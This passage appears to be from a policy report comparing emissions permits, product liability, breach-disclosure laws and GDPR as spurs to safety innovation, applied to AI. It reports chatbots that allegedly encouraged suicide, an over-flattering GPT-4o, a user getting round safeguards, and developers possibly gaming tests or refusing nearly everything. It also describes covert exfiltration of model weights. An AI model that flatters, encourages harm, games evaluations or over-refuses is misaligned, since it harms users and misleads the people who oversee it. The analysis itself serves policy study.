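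| Rule | Scrubbers | Removed less than 90% | Removed exactly 90% | Removed more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 rule | 80 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 1979 rule | 41 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 1990 law | 26 | 4% | 12% | 85% |

Nearly all the scrubbers below 90 percent in the second row belonged to plants that had to remove only 70 percent.

Popp then tested whether patents explained the change. For each year, he added up all earlier patents, giving each a weight that rose as the invention spread and fell as it became outdated:

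weight after s years = e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

With these numbers, a patent has its largest effect after four years. By then, each patent from before 1990 had made new scrubbers remove a negligible 0.0003 percentage points more of the sulphur dioxide. Each patent from the 1990s had added 0.024 points, so a typical year's 66 patents added about 1.6 points. The earlier patents did help power companies by lowering the cost of running a scrubber, which averaged $3.05 million a year. Each one cut that cost by about $4,100 a year, compared with about $6,400 for each patent from the 1990s.

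An invented example shows why. A plant's coal would release 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. Its current scrubber removes 90 percent, so the plant emits 5,000 tons. Engineers can develop one of two improvements. The first makes the scrubber $300,000 a year cheaper to run. The second raises removal to 95 percent, which prevents another 2,500 tons of emissions a year but costs an extra $300,000 a year.

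| Improvement | Company's yearly gain under a 90 percent rule | With permits at $300 a ton | With permits at $100 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to run | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Removes 95 percent | −$300,000 | $450,000 | −$50,000 |

Under the 90 percent rule, the company earns nothing for the extra 2,500 tons, so only the first improvement is worth developing. With permits, it can sell 2,500 more permits, and the second improvement becomes profitable if they sell for more than $120 each.

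Popp adds that exceeding a mandate may be risky. If a regulator responds to better technology by requiring everyone to use it, which economists call the ratchet effect, a company has a reason not to develop it. That reason applies more to the power company than to its supplier, which would sell more of the better scrubbers if the regulator required them.

The cleaner scrubbers of the 1990s may not have been new inventions. According to Taylor and colleagues, the best wet scrubbers already removed 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide in 1989. Power companies may have passed over these designs while 90 percent was enough, then bought them once permits made the extra removal valuable, which would be adoption rather than invention. Popp checked for this by letting patents take 17 years to reach their full effect, and the older patents still made almost no difference. But he assumed that inventions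 spread gradually, so his test could miss designs that companies began to use only when the law changed. His result also rests on 26 scrubbers, and anything else that steadily improved scrubbers through the 1990s could look like the effect of new patents.

Two other studies suggest that permit trading did little to keep the technology improving. *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation* (2005) found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run, but that costs apparently dropped once rather than continuing to fall. Bellas and Lange (2008), in *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, found that the restructuring of electricity markets led to innovations that cut scrubbers' electricity use by 35 to 45 percent, while permit trading brought no similar reduction.

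Permits seem to have given companies a reason to remove more sulphur from each chimney that had a scrubber, and both old and new designs probably helped them do it.

### Low-sulphur coal

Most companies met the 1990 law without a new scrubber. Swift (2001), in *How Environmental Laws Work*, calculated that switching to coal with less sulphur provided 59 percent of the reductions between 1995 and 1999, and scrubbers 35 percent. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, use an earlier count and give the same figure for switching but 28 percent for scrubbers.

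Low-sulphur coal had become cheap because the government had let railways set their own prices from the late 1970s. By 1993, the cost of shipping coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest had fallen by more than half. Schmalensee and Stavins report that about a third of the early fall in emissions came from this change rather than from the permit scheme. To switch to low-sulphur coal, engineers had to adapt boilers and learn to blend different coals, but this took much less invention than developing a better scrubber.

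Cheap coal also reduced the reward for inventing a better scrubber. In 1991 the industry expected permits to cost between $300 and $1,000, but by 1994 they cost about $150, and for much of the next few years about $100. Some companies cancelled orders for scrubbers. Companies built 27 for the first phase, partly because Congress had offered bonus permits for installing them. In a later study that Berkeley Lab summarised, Taylor found that after trading began, patenting dropped to levels not seen since national regulation started in 1970.

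The scheme still succeeded in reducing pollution. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that it cost 15 to 90 percent less than more prescriptive rules would have, and that its benefits, mostly to human health, were more than fifty times its cost. The low price of permits was a sign that Congress could have required larger cuts, but the law did not let the EPA tighten the cap. When the agency tried to do so by other means in 2005, the price rose above $1,200. A court rejected that plan in 2008, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents. An inventor who had counted on the 2005 price would have lost nearly all of the expected reward.

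Taylor and colleagues would prefer a standard that everyone has to meet and that the government reviews about every five years and is expected to tighten. This would give inventors a reason to keep working, but it would also bring back the ratchet effect.

### Paying AI developers to exceed a minimum

A developer under a minimum safety standard would be in a similar position to a power company under the 90 percent rule. If the law allowed its filters to miss 5 percent of dangerous requests, the developer would gain from finding a filter that achieved this with less computing power. The rule would not reward it for spending more to miss only 1 percent. If regulators based future limits on the best developer's current performance, a developer might prefer not to find out how much better it could do, because its best result could become compulsory.

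A government could offset this by rewarding results beyond the minimum. It might charge developers a fee that falls with every improvement, or favour the safest models when it buys AI services. It could also offer a tax credit for safety research, but that would reward spending whether or not the research works. Tradable permits would work badly for AI for the same reason a fleet average would.

Paying for results depends on measuring them. Under the 1990 law, instruments in each chimney had to record emissions every fifteen minutes. Swift puts their cost at almost $1 million a chimney. A company without enough permits faced an automatic penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton and the loss of permits for the following year. Every company complied in each of the first five years. The instruments measured pollution during normal operation, so companies could not prepare for a test as European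 carmakers did.

AI has no equivalent instrument. A filter can record the requests it blocks, but not the dangerous ones it fails to recognise. An auditor could estimate the failures by sending disguised requests to the public service at random times, but would need a large sample. If the true failure rate was 1 percent, a test of 1,000 requests would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, which is too imprecise for rewarding an improvement from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. With 10,000 requests, the typical error would be about 0.1 points. The auditor would also need to keep adding new kinds of attack, and to count the harmless requests the filter blocked, since a developer could otherwise earn the payment by refusing almost everything.

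Even this would cover only failures that are common enough to count. A power plant emits sulphur whenever it burns coal, but a disaster caused by an AI system might happen once or never. A regulator could not pay developers for reducing the number of such disasters, because nearly all of them would report zero. It would have to pay for progress on some measurable warning sign, which would give developers a reason to game the tests.

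## Liability: from medical implants to chatbots

Courts judge liability after an injury has happened, so a regulator doesn't have to measure safety in advance, as it would for a limit or a reward. Most of the evidence on how liability affects invention comes from medicine, where liability has sometimes led to safer devices and sometimes to fewer of them.

### Three effects of expected damages

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put this in economic terms, so that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was.

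Suppose that each year a product earns its maker $20 million and seriously injures ten people, causing each $1 million of harm. A known redesign would cost $3 million a year and prevent six of the injuries. With another $1 million a year, the company's engineers could invent a way to prevent two more. The table gives the company's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
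|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Known redesign | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| Redesign and invention | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Both forms of liability make the known redesign worthwhile, but only strict liability does the same for the invention. Under negligence, a company that adopts the redesign owes nothing for the remaining four injuries, so it gains nothing from an invention that would prevent two of them. Courts might also come to regard the invention as part of reasonable care, which is the ratchet effect again.

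American product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. Most states call it strict, but a person who sues over a product's design usually has to show that a safer, practical design was available. That gives companies more reason to adopt known safer designs than to invent new ones.

Liability can also take a product off the market. If the product in the table earned only $5 million before damages, it would lose money under strict liability in every row, and the company would stop selling it. That is a good result if customers care little for the product, but a bad one if it is worth $30 million a year more to them than they pay and the company can't raise its price enough to cover the damages.

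A supplier may leave the market even sooner. Suppose a chemical company sells $5,000 worth of plastic to a device maker and faces a 1 percent chance of lawsuits that would cost it $40 million. Its expected loss is $400,000, or 80 times its revenue from the sale. The company would do better to refuse the order, however useful the device is.

### Low, moderate and very high liability

In one of the first large studies, *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s by how much each spent on liability insurance. They found that as liability costs rose from low to moderate, companies did more research and introduced more new products, but at very high costs the effect was negative. At the average cost in the data, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent.

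The effect was greater for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to make their products safer. But the study compared different companies rather than following the same ones through a change in the law. A company that launches many unfamiliar products does a lot of research and may also pay more for insurance, which would make liability seem to encourage research more than it does.

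### Limits on damages and medical patents

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) examines what happened when American states reduced doctors' liability. Many states had capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. In the working-paper version, Galasso and Luo (2016) compared patents on medical instruments in states with and without caps between 1985 and 2005. The caps reduced patenting by about 14 percent, mostly after five years. Patents on measuring instruments outside medicine did not fall.

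Galasso and Luo explain this with a model of how doctors choose equipment. A doctor weighs a device's benefit to the patient against the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by its cost to the doctor. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

| Device | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Value to the doctor if a bad outcome costs 250 | Value if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
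| Current | 60 | 10% | 35 | 55 |
| Safer | 55 | 4% | 45 | 53 |
| More effective but riskier | 75 | 18% | 30 | 66 |

Doctors prefer the safer device to the current one only when their liability is high. A cap therefore shrinks the market for safer devices and enlarges the market for riskier, more effective ones. The 14 percent fall suggests the first effect was larger. The fall was concentrated in surgery, orthopaedics and other fields where patients sue often, and was too small to detect in dentistry and optics.

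The caps had no clear effect on the most-cited fifth of patents or the least-cited fifth, so the lost inventions were mostly of moderate importance. Galasso and Luo did not count safety patents separately, so the shift away from safer devices is inferred from which fields lost the most patents. Still, the result shows that customers' liability can affect what firms invent. A hospital that expects to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to buy a safer system, even if nobody can sue the developer.

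### When suppliers of implant materials withdrew

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. The company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the material, about five cents an implant.

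Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. DuPont, Dow Chemical and others stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not drive the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to sell the riskiest class of implants also fell, by about half in their preferred estimate.

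Galasso and Luo tested whether implant makers invented less because they feared lawsuits themselves or because patients no longer wanted implants. They compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced similar American customers and courts but could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, and hospital records showed no clear fall in implant operations. The suppliers' own inventions didn't decline, because implants were a tiny part of the market for polymers.

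Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but stress that the figure is only illustrative. It doesn't fully account for the injuries some of those devices might have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shields a supplier from liability if its material is sound and it takes no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Implant makers remained liable. Four or five years later, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. They did not rise above it, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than postponed. The recovery is weaker evidence than the fall, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and promising to cover their legal costs. The published version of the study (Galasso and Luo 2022) repeats the main finding on implants and polymers.

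### What device makers do while patients are suing them

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category at issue. Rivals were also less likely to apply in that category, but the drop was about half as large. The litigation lasted seven years on average, and new products returned to their usual rate around the second year after it ended.

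The defendants' patenting didn't slow during the lawsuits, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety until the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits also had fewer reports of deaths and injuries. That may be partly because doctors used them less, since the data don't show how many patients received each device.

So companies seem to have invented safer devices and then held them back. One reason is that patients' lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. The rules on such evidence vary by state. California's supreme court ruled in 1974 that the state's ban on it does not apply to strict-liability claims.

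Galasso and Luo also found that public reports of accidents led to lawsuits, while reports that the Food and Drug Administration kept in a little-known, unpublished database did not. A company that publishes its failures may therefore face more lawsuits.

Together, the medical studies suggest that the effect of liability depends as much on who bears it as on how large it is. Liability encouraged safer technology when it fell on the doctor who chose the device or the company that designed it. It did the most damage when it fell on a supplier that had little control over safety and could easily leave the market.

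### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the app's output was protected speech.

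George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that calling a chatbot a product matters because a well-developed body of strict-liability law applies to products. But Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam got around its safeguards, against its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

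*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

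Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The parents of Zane Shamblin, for example, allege that the upgrade to GPT-4o caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Blaming one version may help plaintiffs because they can point to another version as the safer design.

Other suits involve harms besides suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026) describes a family's claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine of their daughter, who later died. A woman in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 university shooting. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026).

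State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A company can respond to that charge by claiming less, without changing its product. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with medical devices, disclosure has given plaintiffs material for their lawsuits.

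In November 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups went further and sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. Such an order would work more like a ban than a requirement to pay for harm.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI added safety features soon after the first lawsuits. Device makers did the opposite. The difference is probably that a software company can change its product in weeks, and each week of delay adds millions of conversations that could lead to claims.

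| Date | Change | New method? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI refers users who mention self-harm to a crisis line | No |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and reminders to take breaks | Mostly no |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, with quiet hours and alerts about possible self-harm | Mostly no |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports that it has retrained ChatGPT's main model to respond better to distressed users | Partly |
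| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | No, a withdrawal |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 | Mostly no |

Most of these features already existed in other products. Google had shown a crisis-line number above the results of searches about suicide since 2010, and parents could already set time limits on phones and game consoles. Facebook had used software to look for signs of suicidal intent since 2017. YouTube was estimating viewers' ages from their behaviour before ChatGPT did. OpenAI had to adapt these ideas to conversations, but that is closer to adopting technology than inventing it.

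The October 2025 retraining is the strongest candidate for safety innovation. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, a problem with no existing solution. It worked with more than 170 mental-health clinicians to define good responses and build tests for them. OpenAI reported that the new version behaved as intended in 91 percent of its hardest conversations about self-harm, up from 77 percent. The training method was familiar, but the tests made a danger easier to measure. But OpenAI wrote the tests itself, so the score is weak evidence that fewer people came to harm.

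The features also did not match the harm very closely. Five of eight coordinated cases described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) involve deaths, and three of those who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls and age prediction would not have helped them, though better responses to distress might have.

### Lawsuits, newspapers and lawmakers

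The timing suggests lawsuits mattered. Character.AI announced its crisis-line message on the day Garcia's suit became public, and OpenAI described its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued. But newspapers reported the Raines' story that day too, and 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children the day before. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on the day of the hearing. California passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn.

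Companies have also acted without a lawsuit. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days, after users complained. That summer, reporters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In October, Meta announced parental controls for teenagers' chats with its AI characters, although it was not a defendant in the Garcia or Raine cases.

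Meta is an imperfect comparison, because a company can fear lawsuits before anyone files one. Meta already faced thousands of claims over social media, and in March 2026 juries found social media companies liable for harm to young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Publicity alone can also spur invention. Galasso and Luo (2024) mention an earlier finding that news coverage of CT scanner accidents increased innovation across the industry, especially in features that reduce radiation.

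The lawsuits also created some of the publicity, since the chat records in the complaints gave newspapers and senators much of their evidence. The lawsuits probably sped up features that companies already knew how to build, though nobody can say by how much. If the coordinated cases go to trial, internal documents may help clarify this by showing what OpenAI had planned before August 2025 and why it changed course.

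### Punitive damages for near misses

Existing liability gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $100 million. It would rationally refuse to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the danger.

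Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a remedy in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been enormous. Suppose a release is likely to cause one such near miss, with $1 million of actual damage. If a court charged the developer for the $1 billion of expected harm as well, the $300 million safeguard would be worth buying. Weil would also apply strict liability to the training and release of dangerous models, and require developers to carry insurance coverage that rises with their models' abilities.

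Under this plan, a developer would gain from any method that made near misses rarer by addressing their common cause. If the method only suppressed the small incidents, the punitive damages would lead to another kind of test gaming.

A court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the award would vary by the same factor. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Under that guideline, the award in the example would be less than $10 million, too little to pay for the safeguard. Weil's plan therefore needs changes in legal doctrine, and even a statute might face a constitutional challenge.

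Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses too. A duty to report incidents would help, but a large penalty would still discourage engineers from writing down how bad an incident might have been. Lowering the penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly could reduce this problem.

### Proof of causation

Even an ordinary claim can fail if the victim can't prove that the AI system caused the harm. Suicide usually has several causes, and in the Florida shooting, any harm ChatGPT caused came through another person's crime. If courts demand too much proof, developers will pay for only a fraction of the harm and invest too little in preventing it.

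One advantage of chatbots here is that they often leave a complete record of what they told the user. Courts can also make the company produce technical evidence. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets a court presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. This presumption would strengthen the incentive, but it would also make some companies pay for harm they didn't cause. Neither the presumption nor the technical evidence helps much when a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer and leaves no record.

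### Insurers and open models

Insurers may refuse to cover risks they can't estimate. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would amount to a ban.

One response would be for frontier developers to pool liability, as nuclear reactor operators do. American law has long required those operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of a larger accident, up to a limit. A similar pool would give each developer a reason to watch the others, although they would still pay nothing for harm above the limit. Insurers could also reward better safeguards with lower premiums. But they have little data on severe AI accidents, so at first they might rely on checklists. Premiums would then depend on whether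 developers met a design standard, rather than on how much harm they were likely to cause.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, face a problem like DuPont's. They may earn little or nothing from a model, can't control how people change it, and could face enormous claims. They might stop releasing models, which would hurt the small companies and researchers who build on them, as implant makers were hurt.

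The law that brought suppliers back to the implant industry would suit only some AI companies. A firm that rents out computers or sells chips resembles DuPont, because it supplies something general and doesn't design the final product. Shielding it from liability would probably reduce safety very little, unless it knew of a dangerous use and could stop it. An open-model developer chooses how to train its model and whether to release it, so it has much more influence over the danger than DuPont had over a jaw implant. A full exemption would remove its reason to look for safeguards that survive when users modify the model, one of the inventions open models most need. A narrower exemption could cover models too weak to cause severe harm and leave developers liable for the most capable ones.

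## Data-protection and security duties

Unlike liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, a security duty requires the company to guard something beforehand, such as customers' data or a model's weights, or to tell people when it has failed to. Companies have had such duties for more than twenty years and have mostly responded by adopting existing technology or spending money on compliance.

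### Laws that make companies admit a breach

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to warn people when someone gained unauthorized access to their personal information. By 2018 every state had such a law. These laws do not prescribe any security measures. Lawmakers hoped that people who received a warning would guard their bank accounts, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to send one.

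In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimate that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States passed their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints in states that had just passed one with the change in states that had not. They explain in an earlier version of the paper that the complaints did not record how the thief got the information. They measured all identity theft and attributed the change to breaches, because the laws should not affect identity theft that starts with, say, a stolen wallet.

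The estimate grew as the researchers added data. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that the first version, whose data ended in 2007, found a fall of only about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant according to the blog post *Please read more carefully*. Even the final figure cannot show whether companies improved their security or customers just took more care.

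Breach counts can mislead because many breaches become public only when a law forces companies to report them, so a new law can appear to cause breaches. Two later studies that used breach counts disagree. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in their number. It also found that companies under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and fix weak internal controls, which are useful changes but not inventions.

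*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) directly measured how up to date companies kept their web server software. A web server usually sends visitors its software version along with the page, and the Internet Archive had saved this information for 213,810 American companies. To study California's breach disclosure law, Murciano-Goroff compared California-based restaurants, shops, clinics and other businesses with mostly local customers to similar businesses elsewhere, before and after the law. The main results cover about 15,000 companies that used Apache, a free server program that they had to update themselves.

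The law led Californian companies to run software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have, at a time when the average version was 19 months old. That is an improvement of 1.7 to 2.7 percent, depending on how one treats companies that hid their version number. At companies with more than 250 employees, the software was about six weeks newer. The law had no detectable effect on users of Microsoft's server software, but the data on its versions were less detailed.

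In Murciano-Goroff's model, a busy health-care website running year-old software was about 40 percent more likely to suffer a publicised hack than one running month-old software. But the law had only a slight effect on updating, and firms that install updates are adopting technology rather than inventing it.

Many of the laws exempt a company from sending warnings if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals in states with breach laws encrypted more of their data. The exemption rewards a particular method, as a design standard does, and it spread a technology that was already decades old.

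The response may be weak partly because breaches cost companies little. Romanosky and colleagues cite one study in which share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day of the news and soon recovered. In another, sales rose more over the following year at breached companies than at other companies.

### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, to have a lawful reason for doing so and to build data protection into its products. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

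*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new ones then fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so the losses included apps that many people would have used. Janßen and colleagues attribute both the disappearances and the fall in launches to the GDPR.

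A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed many of the apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would purge outdated apps, and its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although its developers faced the same law. The purge probably explains much of the disappearance, as the critics argue. It explains less of the fall in launches, although they suggest that Google's stricter review of new apps also contributed to that fall.

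Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The most common complaint, from 85 percent, was administrative burden.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, looked beyond apps, using a survey of German companies from 2011 to 2020. They compared companies whose managers said that data-protection rules affected their innovation with similar companies whose managers said the rules did not. The GDPR did not significantly change innovation overall, but it raised the share of sales from improved products by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the share from entirely new products by 0.9 points. Blind and colleagues suggest that companies reorganised their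 data and found ways to improve what they already sold, but had less time and money for new products. The comparison depends on managers' judgement of whether the rules affected innovation, and covers only the law's first three years.

Neither study measured privacy innovation. An app that made money by selling users' data counts as lost innovation when it closes, though lawmakers may have intended it to close. The surviving apps became less intrusive, but partly because of a trend that began before the GDPR. Higher sales of an improved product also don't show whether it protects its users.

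The best evidence of privacy innovation comes from start-ups. In *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, Martin, Matt and colleagues studied a small number of them while the GDPR was coming in. According to Blind and colleagues' summary, the law encouraged new privacy features and created demand for products that help other companies comply, such as encryption tools and compliance software, but it also made some companies abandon products. The sample is too small to show how common either response was. Compliance software may also make the paperwork cheaper without improving privacy.

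Several of the best-known privacy technologies are older than the GDPR. In 2006, cryptographers published differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide any one person's data. The first method for running any calculation on encrypted data followed in 2009. The GDPR may have encouraged later improvements to both. Meyers and de Streel cite America's lead in privacy technology as a disappointment for Europe, but that lead doesn't rule out an effect from the GDPR, because American companies with European customers have to comply too.

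### Why regulators can't simply demand results

Breaches are too rare for a regulator to set a maximum number and let companies decide how to meet it, even if it would prefer that approach. In an average year, only about 4 in 10,000 of the companies in Murciano-Goroff's data suffered a publicised hack. At that rate, a company would have a 99.6 percent chance of going ten years without one. A company with twice the risk would have a 99.2 percent chance, so a clean record is almost no evidence of good security.

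Many breaches also stay hidden. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by an American research organisation, notes that most intrusions by highly skilled groups go undetected for years. A penalty for each discovered breach would give companies a reason not to look for breaches.

The usual alternative is a checklist of protections, but a company can pass one and still be insecure. RAND describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND warns that a detailed checklist can distract a company from its own weak points, while a vague one leaves companies with very different ideas of what is secure.

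The closest thing to a performance test is red-teaming, in which a company hires skilled attackers to see whether they can get in. It can reveal weaknesses that no checklist mentions, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers failed with the time and access they had. A company could game the test by hiring a weak team or putting its most vulnerable systems off limits.

### What a thief could do with a model's weights

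Training a frontier model requires vast amounts of computing power and data, but running one is cheap. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copied the weights would have the trained model without paying to train it.

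A developer can filter requests to its own service and ban a user who seems to be planning an attack, but it can't do either when the thief runs the model on other computers. The thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody could recall the stolen copies.

Developers would protect their model weights to some extent without any rule, because they want to keep them from competitors. But they compare the cost of better security with their own losses from theft, not with the harm a stolen model might do to others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

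### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last two columns roughly sort examples of these measures by whether a developer could buy or organise them in 2024.

| Level | Attackers | Available in 2024 | Needed more development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates | Nothing |
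| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted storage, outside security reviews | Little |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Strictly limited access to the weights, advanced red-teaming | Reliable detection of malicious inputs |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | More guards, bans on personal devices, vetting of investors | Confidential computing for AI chips |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Tamper-resistant hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights |

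Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, so someone who takes over the rest of the machine can't read them. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible soon but not yet ready for use. RAND also concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5, even though it had left out measures that would require novel research.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes security problems that remained two years later. The draft comes from a task force that wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some confidential computing, but part of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also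 combine several permitted operations to extract the weights. Detecting data that a skilled adversary has tampered with is an open research problem.

Researchers have begun to invent new defences against the theft of model weights. An attacker who controls a developer's servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks a random sample of answers for such hidden data. *CloakLM* (2026) uses software to disguise how the weights are arranged in a chip's memory while the model is in use. *CloakLM* calls protecting weights a "core business and national security requirement", so research like this may happen without a legal duty.

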